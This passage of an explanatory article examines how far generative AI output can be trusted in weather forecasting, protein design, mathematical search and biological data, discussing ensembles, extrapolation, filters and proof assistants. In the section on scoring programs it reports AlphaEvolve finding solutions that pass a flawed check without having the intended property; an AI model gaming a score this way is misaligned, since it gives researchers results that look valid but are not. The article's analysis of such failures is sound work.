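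ECMWF's own ensemble is overconfident about temperatures near the ground. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found ratios of 0.65 to 0.7 for its shortest forecasts over land in 2022, rising to about 0.88 at five days.

A ratio of 1, like good calibration, does not show that the warning distinguishes risky days from safe ones. Forecasters can check whether it does by grouping forecasts by spread and comparing spread with error in each group.

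### How GenCast produces an ensemble

*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) introduced GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind. The 2023 preprint, *GenCast*, describes how the model was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018. ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

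To forecast the weather 12 hours ahead, the program starts from random noise and removes it in steps, as an image generator does. The network also receives the current weather and the weather 12 hours earlier. The program adds the result, a predicted change, to the current weather. It then repeats the procedure from the new state, for a total of 30 rounds in a 15-day forecast. Different noise gives a different forecast, so 50 runs give an ensemble of 50 members. Price and colleagues also vary the starting conditions slightly.

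They compared GenCast with ECMWF's ensemble on weather from 2019, using the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). For members *x*ⱼ and an outcome *y*, it is

CRPS = mean of |*x*ⱼ − *y*| − ½ · mean of |*x*ⱼ − *x*ₖ|,

where the second mean covers all pairs of members. Lower is better. The first term penalises members that are far from the outcome, and the second keeps an ensemble from gaining by understating its uncertainty. GenCast did significantly better on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length.

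GenCast's ratio of spread to error was usually close to 1. An ensemble made by running GraphCast, an earlier AI model, from varied starting conditions was consistently overconfident. GraphCast is deterministic, meaning it gives one forecast for each set of starting conditions, and its training rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Varying the starting conditions was therefore not enough to represent the uncertainty.

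GenCast also did well on extremes. If preparing for a heatwave costs one twentieth of the loss it would prevent, preparing is worthwhile when the heatwave's probability is above 5%. For such decisions about extreme heat one day ahead, GenCast's forecasts had 1.9 times the economic value of ECMWF's. But heat this extreme occurs roughly once every seven years, so the 40 years of training data should contain several examples. The result is therefore weak evidence of GenCast's skill at forecasting heat beyond the training record.

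In the 2025 version of his paper, Rathkopf attributes part of GenCast's reliability to physics-informed loss functions, which would penalise physically impossible forecasts during training. The main text of the *GenCast* preprint does not support this. It describes a "standard diffusion model denoising objective" and mentions no physical penalty. For his claim, Rathkopf cites a 2021 review that predates GenCast. He is right that physics enters through the ERA5 training data, but a model trained on physically consistent data can still produce inconsistent forecasts.

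### Training without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a deterministic AI model that needs relatively little compute to train. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so they removed every training example with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This excluded roughly the storms of categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of all the data.

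They also prepared a training set of the same size that kept the strong storms, and two sets that each excluded strong storms from only one ocean basin. They trained five networks on each set and five on the full data, each from different random weights. They then ran each network from 51 slightly different starting conditions on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, defined as those with a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5.

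| Training data | Forecasts of category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All data | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong storms removed throughout the tropics | Far too weak |
| Strong storms removed from one basin | Strengthening in that basin, but less accurate than with all data |

Hurricane Lee, a category 5 storm in 2023, shows how misleading the forecasts could be. When the training data included strong storms, almost every member reached category 5, about a day late. When it did not, all 255 members predicted a moderate storm that would weaken at first and then recover very slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. Nothing in the forecast indicated that this was wrong.

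The results were similar across all 20 test storms. When the forecasts began before a storm became strong, the networks predicted some strengthening on the first day, which then slowed sharply near the limit of the training data. When the forecasts began with a storm already beyond that limit, the networks predicted that it would weaken.

A distributional filter would very likely have missed the forecasts that began with a weak storm, because their starting conditions were ordinary and the predicted storms stayed close to the range of the training data. It would have been more likely to flag an accurate forecast of a category 5 storm.

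The training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Such storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. The networks could extrapolate usefully to a new basin when the training data contained strong tropical cyclones from another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the networks predicted strengthening for every test storm in that basin, often to well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data.

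Checking the forecasts for physical consistency would not have identified the bad ones. In a real cyclone, the inward force from the pressure difference roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance whether or not the training data contained strong storms.

Sun and colleagues tested only one model, and GenCast might behave differently. They expect other AI models to have the same limitation because they learn in much the same way, but confirming this would require repeating the retraining, which takes a lot of compute.

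### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used real events instead of withheld data. They identified temperatures and wind speeds in 2018 and 2020 that broke the local record for the month in ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. They compared three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, HRES.

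The AI models generally matched or beat HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES had smaller errors on all three kinds of record at nearly every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. The models also tended to fail on the same events. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

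Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect forecast of the average. Suppose that on certain days the temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 30 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and that the record is 33 °C. A perfect forecast of the average would be 30 °C, which is too low by an average of 3.9 °C on days that break the record and 4.7 °C on days above 34 °C. The error grows with the margin above the record because the test selects days that turned out hot. HRES is a single simulation rather than an average, so this kind of test favours it.

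Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection. In one check, they used only cases in which both HRES and GraphCast predicted a record, and HRES still did better. However, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison on a coarser grid and found that the ranking for heat and cold depended on the reference dataset. The AI models did better when judged against ERA5, and HRES did better when judged against ECMWF's operational *analysis*, its estimate of the current weather. For heat, the ranking changed with the dataset even for records that both kinds of model had predicted. The finding that HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records was more robust.

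*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated each model's forecasts in the same way before comparing them. The AI models then usually had more potential than the physics-based models to predict extremes, including records. The recalibration used the test data, so forecasters might not achieve the same gains in practice.

Comparing ensembles avoids the problem of comparing an average with a single simulation. Wessel and colleagues tested GenCast and WeatherNext 2, a later model introduced in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025). The table shows their results for record heat over land in 2022, checked against ECMWF's analysis. The last column shows the number of records that occurred divided by the number the ensemble predicted three days ahead, so a figure above 1 means the ensemble predicted too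 few.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records observed / predicted |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

Measurements from 5,778 weather stations also showed an advantage for the AI models, but a smaller one. Between 50% and 52% of station records were hotter than every AI ensemble member, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF. The choice of reference again mattered, as the AI models' lead over ECMWF was inconsistent when measured against ERA5. ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's analysis about 796,000, counted separately for each place and time, but only 317,000 appeared in both.

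Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's on records set in 2022. Against ERA5, all four scored better overall for record heat and cold, but the results for wind were mixed. Those scores also cover cases where no record was set, in which an ensemble scores better by avoiding false alarms. That is useful, but it is not evidence that a model can predict unprecedented heat. For heat two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement over ECMWF's ensemble came from cases where no record was set, and it scored 3% worse on the records that did occur.

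### Why a local record may not be new to a model

These results are compatible with the cyclone experiment because a local record can fall within the range of the training data. A temperature that breaks the record in London can be ordinary in Seville, and a model trained on global data has learned from both. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such generalisation may be possible when similar extremes have occurred in other regions.

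Similarly, good forecasts of recent cyclones do not show how a model would handle a storm stronger than any in its training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. The model behind WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 whose predicted tracks could be scored. But both it and GenCast tended to underestimate peak winds, and their ensembles had calibration errors. Strong winds still went with low pressure in the forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis. This suggests that a model can learn a realistic relationship between wind and pressure and still underestimate a storm's strength.

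### Members that are wrong together

GenCast varies the noise and starting conditions across its ensemble, but every member uses the same learned weights, so the ensemble's spread also depends on the training data. If those data give no basis for predicting a stronger storm, every member can underestimate its strength. Training separate networks did not solve this in the cyclone experiment, where five networks trained on the same record made the same error. Language models from different companies can also share errors, and in both cases measuring disagreement between the models does not reveal the errors they share.

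The members of a physics-based ensemble can also all be wrong at once. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble had predicted 12 and 36 hours earlier. GenCast, however, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

The ratio of spread to error can hide such failures because it averages over mostly ordinary weather. Suppose an ensemble makes 1,000 forecasts with a spread of 2 °C and a typical error of 2 °C, then misses one extreme heatwave by 10 °C with the same spread. The ratio for all 1,001 forecasts is still 0.99. Sun and colleagues found a similar problem with standard accuracy scores, which were about the same for networks trained with and without strong cyclones.

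Rathkopf treats spread among ensemble members as a way to detect hallucinations, with unstable predictions appearing as outliers and reliable features recurring across members. But much of the spread in a weather ensemble represents real uncertainty about the weather. An outlying member may be the only one that correctly predicts a dangerous storm, so a forecaster who discarded outliers would lose some of the warnings that ensembles are meant to provide.

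### What daily verification adds

Daily comparison with observations can reveal errors that all members share, because it does not depend on disagreement between them. It also provides the data to correct regular errors. For the statistical correction in the table, Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to estimate, for each place and forecast length, how to adjust the ensemble's mean and spread. The corrected variance is

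*γ* + *δ* · *s*²,

where *s* is the original spread. In the five-day example, *γ* = 0 and *δ* = 4 would double the spread from 1 °C to 2 °C, matching the typical error. For ECMWF's ensemble, the correction greatly reduced the share of records that every member missed, but the corrected forecasts then predicted too many records.

Rare events provide much less evidence. Van Velthoven and colleagues measured how far each 2022 heat record exceeded the old one, in units of the local year-to-year variation. Only 28 cases exceeded the old record by more than two units, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. Forecasts can also be verified only after the event. If the training data had really lacked strong cyclones, Hurricane Lee would have been among the first evidence of the problem, too late for anyone relying on the forecast.

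Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend running physics-based and AI models side by side. A physics-based model uses physical equations to calculate how a storm develops, so it does not need past examples of equally strong storms. If it predicts a category 5 storm and every AI member predicts a weaker one, forecasters have a warning before the storm arrives. But the two kinds of forecast are not fully independent. GenCast was trained on a reanalysis made with an earlier version of ECMWF's model, and in daily use it starts from ECMWF's estimate of the current weather, so an error in that estimate can affect both.

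## Inventing proteins and proofs that can then be tested

Researchers often want a generative model to produce proteins or mathematical objects unlike those in its training data. A new protein or mathematical object does not have to match anything that already exists, whereas a weather forecast is wrong if the real weather turns out differently. Researchers can then test the output by making the protein or checking the proof.

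### Proteins designed by "hallucination"

Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, designed proteins by searching for sequences that a structure predictor was confident about. The predictor, trRosetta, takes an amino acid sequence and gives a probability distribution for the distance between each pair of residues. These distributions are narrow for natural proteins and broad for random sequences, which almost never have a fixed shape.

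The search started from a random sequence of 100 amino acids, and the aim was to narrow the predicted distance distributions. The score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each predicted distribution and a background distribution. If the background is uniform over ten distance ranges, a uniform prediction scores zero, and a prediction with all its probability in one range scores ln 10, or about 2.3.

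At each step, the program replaced one randomly chosen amino acid and ran the predictor again. It kept every change that raised the score, and kept a change that lowered the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* fell as the search went on. For example, a drop of 0.05 is accepted 61% of the time when *T* is 0.1 but 0.7% of the time when *T* is 0.01. Accepting some drops early helps the search leave dead ends. After about 20,000 steps, the predictions were nearly always at least as sharp as those for natural proteins.

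The team borrowed the word "hallucination" from image software that alters a picture until a network recognises, say, a face in it. A hallucinated protein is a proposed design, so it is not necessarily an error. Its predicted structure is false only if the real protein folds differently or not at all.

The search produced 2,000 designs. Their sequences were essentially unrelated to natural ones. The closest database match was typically so weak that chance alone would produce one as good in about one search in six. Their predicted structures were less novel, with an average similarity of 0.78 to the closest known structure, on a scale where 1 means identical. A distributional filter based on sequences would probably have rejected nearly all of the designs, while one based on structures might have accepted many.

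The team then had bacteria make 129 of the proteins.

| Result | Proteins |
|---|---|
| Made in the laboratory | 129 |
| Formed single molecules or small clusters, with the expected kind of fold | 27 |
| Stayed folded above 70 °C | 21 |
| Detailed structure determined | 3 |

Circular dichroism, the test for the 27 successes, shows roughly how much of a protein forms coils or sheets, but not where each part lies. The three detailed structures are stronger evidence. Their backbones differed from the predictions by typical distances of 1.8, 2.5 and 3.7 Å. In the third, each half matched the prediction well on its own, but the halves fitted together somewhat differently than predicted. The team had also changed some of that protein's surface residues before determining its structure.

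Before the laboratory work, the team simulated the folding of all 129 proteins with Rosetta, a program that is based on physical energies and was not used to design them. For 82 of the proteins, the simulation ended close to the predicted structure. Since only 27 proteins succeeded in the laboratory, at least 55 of those 82 failed. A protein can have a plausible fold and still clump together or never form properly in a cell.

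### More successes per protein made

Later programs design *binders*, proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a molecule on a cancer cell. According to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*, success rates before the recent AI methods were generally below 1% or 0.01%, depending on the target. Researchers therefore had to make and screen very large numbers of candidates.

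BindCraft designs protein binders by searching for sequences that AlphaFold 2 rates highly. It calculates which changes to a sequence would raise the scores fastest, rather than trying changes at random. In *Protein binders out of the computer*, its developers explain that they wanted researchers to need only a handful of designs per target. *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft*, by Pacesa, Nickel, Schellhaas and colleagues (2025), reports success rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target. The overall rate was 46%, according to Princeton University's *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2026).

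A newer program, NVIDIA's *Proteina Complexa*, generates a binder's sequence and structure together. NVIDIA and its partners screened over a million candidates against 133 targets and report success rates of up to 63.5%. Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because some targets are much easier than others. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*, an independent study, used BindCraft to design short protein fragments. This worked for the cancer protein MDM2 and a site on the protein WDR5, but none of the fragments for the PD-1/PD-L1 interface, a target of cancer drugs, showed detectable binding.

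### When the score is also the filter

A search for sequences with high confidence scores will also find sequences on which the predictor is overconfident. Suppose a design's score is its true quality plus the predictor's error, and that across possible sequences the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Designs that score 4 then have an average true quality of 2 and an average error of 2.

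If a developer filters these designs with the same predictor, they all score 4 again and pass. A second predictor with independent errors of the same size would give them an average score of 2, revealing that the first predictor's scores were too high. If the second predictor shares some of the first one's errors, its average will be between 2 and 4.

BindCraft therefore uses different programs for design and filtering, as *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes. It designs binders with five models of AlphaFold-Multimer to avoid relying on one model's biases. Another network rewrites the parts of the sequence that do not touch the target. The single-protein version of AlphaFold 2 and a physics-based program, PyRosetta, then filter the results. The two versions of AlphaFold probably share some errors because they were trained on much of the same data, so PyRosetta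 provides a more independent check.

Changing only the sequence can repair some failed designs. *AlphaFold2 and Deep Learning for Elucidating Enzyme Conformational Flexibility* reports that researchers rescued failed designs from both Rosetta and AlphaFold 2 by generating new sequences with another network, ProteinMPNN. This suggests that the intended shapes were often sound and that the original programs' ratings of their own sequences were too high.

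In *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin (2026) measured how much a separate filter helps. They collected 614 proteins that earlier studies had designed with Rosetta and tested in the laboratory. Rosetta had given all of them favourable energies, but only 269 (44%) succeeded, so checking the energies again would have removed few, if any, of the failures.

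Garcia and colleagues then scored the designs with networks that had not been used to make them, leaving out 44 designs whose structures were already public. AUROCs ranged from 0.60 for AlphaFold 3's pLDDT to 0.72 for the pLDDT of ESMFold, another structure predictor. Keeping the half with the highest scores raised the success rate from 39% to 57%. This implies that about 21% of the discarded designs had also worked.

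The gain was modest partly because 65% of the failures were due to proteins clumping or not dissolving, which these networks did not learn to predict. The scores also depended on the type of fold. Failed designs with easy folds often scored higher than successful designs with difficult ones, so no single threshold worked for all folds.

Filters for binders have similar problems. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*, the paper on another design program called Genie 3, uses AlphaFold 3 to judge binders and notes that this kind of filter has high false positive rates. A computer filter can reduce the number of proteins researchers have to make, but they still need to test those proteins in the laboratory.

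### Language models that write programs

In some mathematical problems, researchers can calculate the property they want exactly and use the result as a score. A search can then both optimise this score and filter by it without finding false successes.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced Google DeepMind's FunSearch. A language model receives some of the best programs found so far and writes variations on them. A second program runs and scores each variation and keeps only those that score well, so FunSearch can tolerate many mistakes by the language model.

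One of FunSearch's results concerns *cap sets*. A cap set is a set of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, no three of which lie on a line, where lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other. In two dimensions, the four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, and no five points do. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

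Finding such a set is hard because the eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points and about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible selections, but a program can check a proposed set in a fraction of a second. For any two points, exactly one other point completes the line, and its coordinates follow from a simple sum. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs, and the program confirms for each pair that the point completing the line is not in the set.

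*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to longer programs. It can change hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch typically changed 10 to 20 lines and needed millions. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's method from 1969 needs 49. A program can check the new method by multiplying out its formulas and comparing the coefficients with those of the ordinary method. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, and the new method is correct if and only if they all match.

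The score is less reliable when it only approximates the property that researchers want. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it sometimes produced solutions that scored well without having the desired property. For example, a scoring program might test whether a function is always positive by checking it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20π*x*) would pass because it equals 1 at all those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

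Writing a good scoring program can therefore be a large part of the work. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how researchers use the system, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. The study calls this process "intentmaking".

### Proofs that a computer can check

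A score can establish that one object has a property, but many mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases and need a proof. Georgiev and colleagues used three AI systems in turn to get one. AlphaEvolve found a pattern for building small *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction, in three-dimensional grids with *p* points along each side. For suitable primes *p*, it gives sets of at most

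¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛

points, or 53 of the 125 points when *p* is 5. Another system, Deep Think, wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into the language of Lean. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it themselves.

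A counterexample can be much easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that turn one set of coordinates into another using only addition and multiplication. It held that such a function can be reversed by another of the same kind if its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it stretches volume at each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* prints it in full. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with coordinates

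(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The function sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so it cannot be reversed. Showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes longer but needs only ordinary algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified the counterexample with Isabelle, another proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

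The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture could not be checked this way. The conjecture concerns *polytopes*, which are shapes with flat sides, such as cubes, in any number of dimensions. A polytope's *diameter* is the number of edges on the shortest route between its two furthest-apart corners. A cube has a diameter of 3. The original Hirsch conjecture said that a polytope with *n* sides in *d* dimensions has a diameter of at most *n* − *d*, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3.

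Francisco Santos disproved the original Hirsch conjecture in 2010. Researchers later checked two smaller counterexamples by computer in *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture* (2023). These polytopes have 20 and 23 dimensions, with 36,425 and 73,224 corners, few enough for a program to list them all.

The polynomial version made the weaker claim that some polynomial in *n* and *d* limits the diameter of every polytope. This claim is false. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released an AI-written disproof on 24 November 2026. Kalai had led an open online collaboration on the question in 2010. The simplex method is a standard way to solve optimisation problems, and its textbook form moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope. The disproof implies that on some problems the number of moves must grow faster than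 any polynomial.

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the mathematician Huiberts reports an AI model's estimate that the smallest polytope in the disproof has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions. Writing out that number would take about ten billion billion digits, so nobody could list the polytope's corners. The proof assistant Lean could still check the disproof because the argument is finite. Huiberts had not read the proof but believed the result because it had passed Lean.

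Proof assistants do not check that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so somebody still has to read the definitions and the theorem. These are usually much shorter than the proof.

Translating an argument into a formal language can also expose errors in fluent text. In a blog post quoted in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician describes asking Fable and ChatGPT to write an account of a theory needed for a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A company formalising the account found a counterexample to one of the claims in it.

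### How strict a check has to be

A generator can be useful even if nearly all its proposals are wrong, as long as the check is strict and takes little time and money. If one proposal in 1,000 is right, a developer who generates 100,000 will get about 100 right proposals and 99,900 wrong ones. The table assumes every check accepts all the right proposals.

| Check | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are right |
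|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Passes 1% of wrong proposals | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| Two independent checks, each passing 1% | 100 | about 10 | 91% |
| The same 1% check, run twice | 100 | 999 | 9% |

If only about one proposal in a thousand is correct, a check that passes 1% of wrong proposals leaves about ten false results for each true one. A second check whose errors are independent of the first removes nearly all of these false results, but repeating the same check removes none if it makes the same errors each time.

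A better generator or a computer filter helps protein designers much more than it helps mathematicians who have a fast, exact check, because laboratory tests are expensive. A computer can test 1,000 cap sets in minutes at most. If a laboratory test costs $200, finding one successful protein costs about $200,000 when one design in 1,000 succeeds, but about $435 at BindCraft's overall success rate of 46%.

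### Invented effects in biological data

Some generated output has no comparable test. In an Opinion article in the journal *Patterns*, the computational biologist Thomas Burger examines ten uses of generative AI in research on genes, proteins and other molecules. According to ScienceAlert, he mainly distinguishes output that researchers treat as an idea to test from output that they treat as evidence. If a model proposes a useless drug, an experiment will expose the mistake, but if the model adds a false signal to experimental data, researchers may report a biological effect that does not exist.

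Suppose researchers measure a protein in 20 patients and 20 healthy people. The averages differ by 0.4 units, and the standard deviation in each group is 1 unit. The standard error of the difference is √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.32, so the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then use a generative model to add 180 simulated people to each group, reproducing the averages and variation of the real data. The standard error falls to √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1, so the same difference is now four standard errors. By the usual calculation, chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 16,000 studies. But the researchers have not measured anyone new, and every simulated person may look ordinary, so a distributional filter would find nothing wrong.

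A model can also hide a real effect. With 20 people in each group, a true difference of 0.8 units is about 2.5 standard errors, which most researchers would count as significant. If a program that fills in or cleans up the measurements doubles their standard deviation, the same difference falls to about 1.3 standard errors. Burger told ScienceAlert that this kind of change to real data during processing is a more common danger than a wholly invented finding.

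*Anticipating hallucinated scientific discoveries in biology* (2026), from CEA, the French research organisation where Burger works, gives an example of how to reduce the risk. Adding generated patients to the disease group is very risky, because any errors distort the picture of the disease. Burger argues that adding generated people to the healthy group is safer, because more data on healthy people are available for training, and because errors there would make the group more varied, which makes false discoveries less likely. The second reason fails if the model generates people who are too similar to one another, because the healthy group will then look less varied than it is, and chance differences will look significant.

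Burger told ScienceAlert that "it is possible to have hallucinations that lead to genuine discoveries", but he would expect these to be validated like any other finding. For generated patients, that means measuring the protein in new, real patients, which takes the time and money that the generated data were supposed to save.
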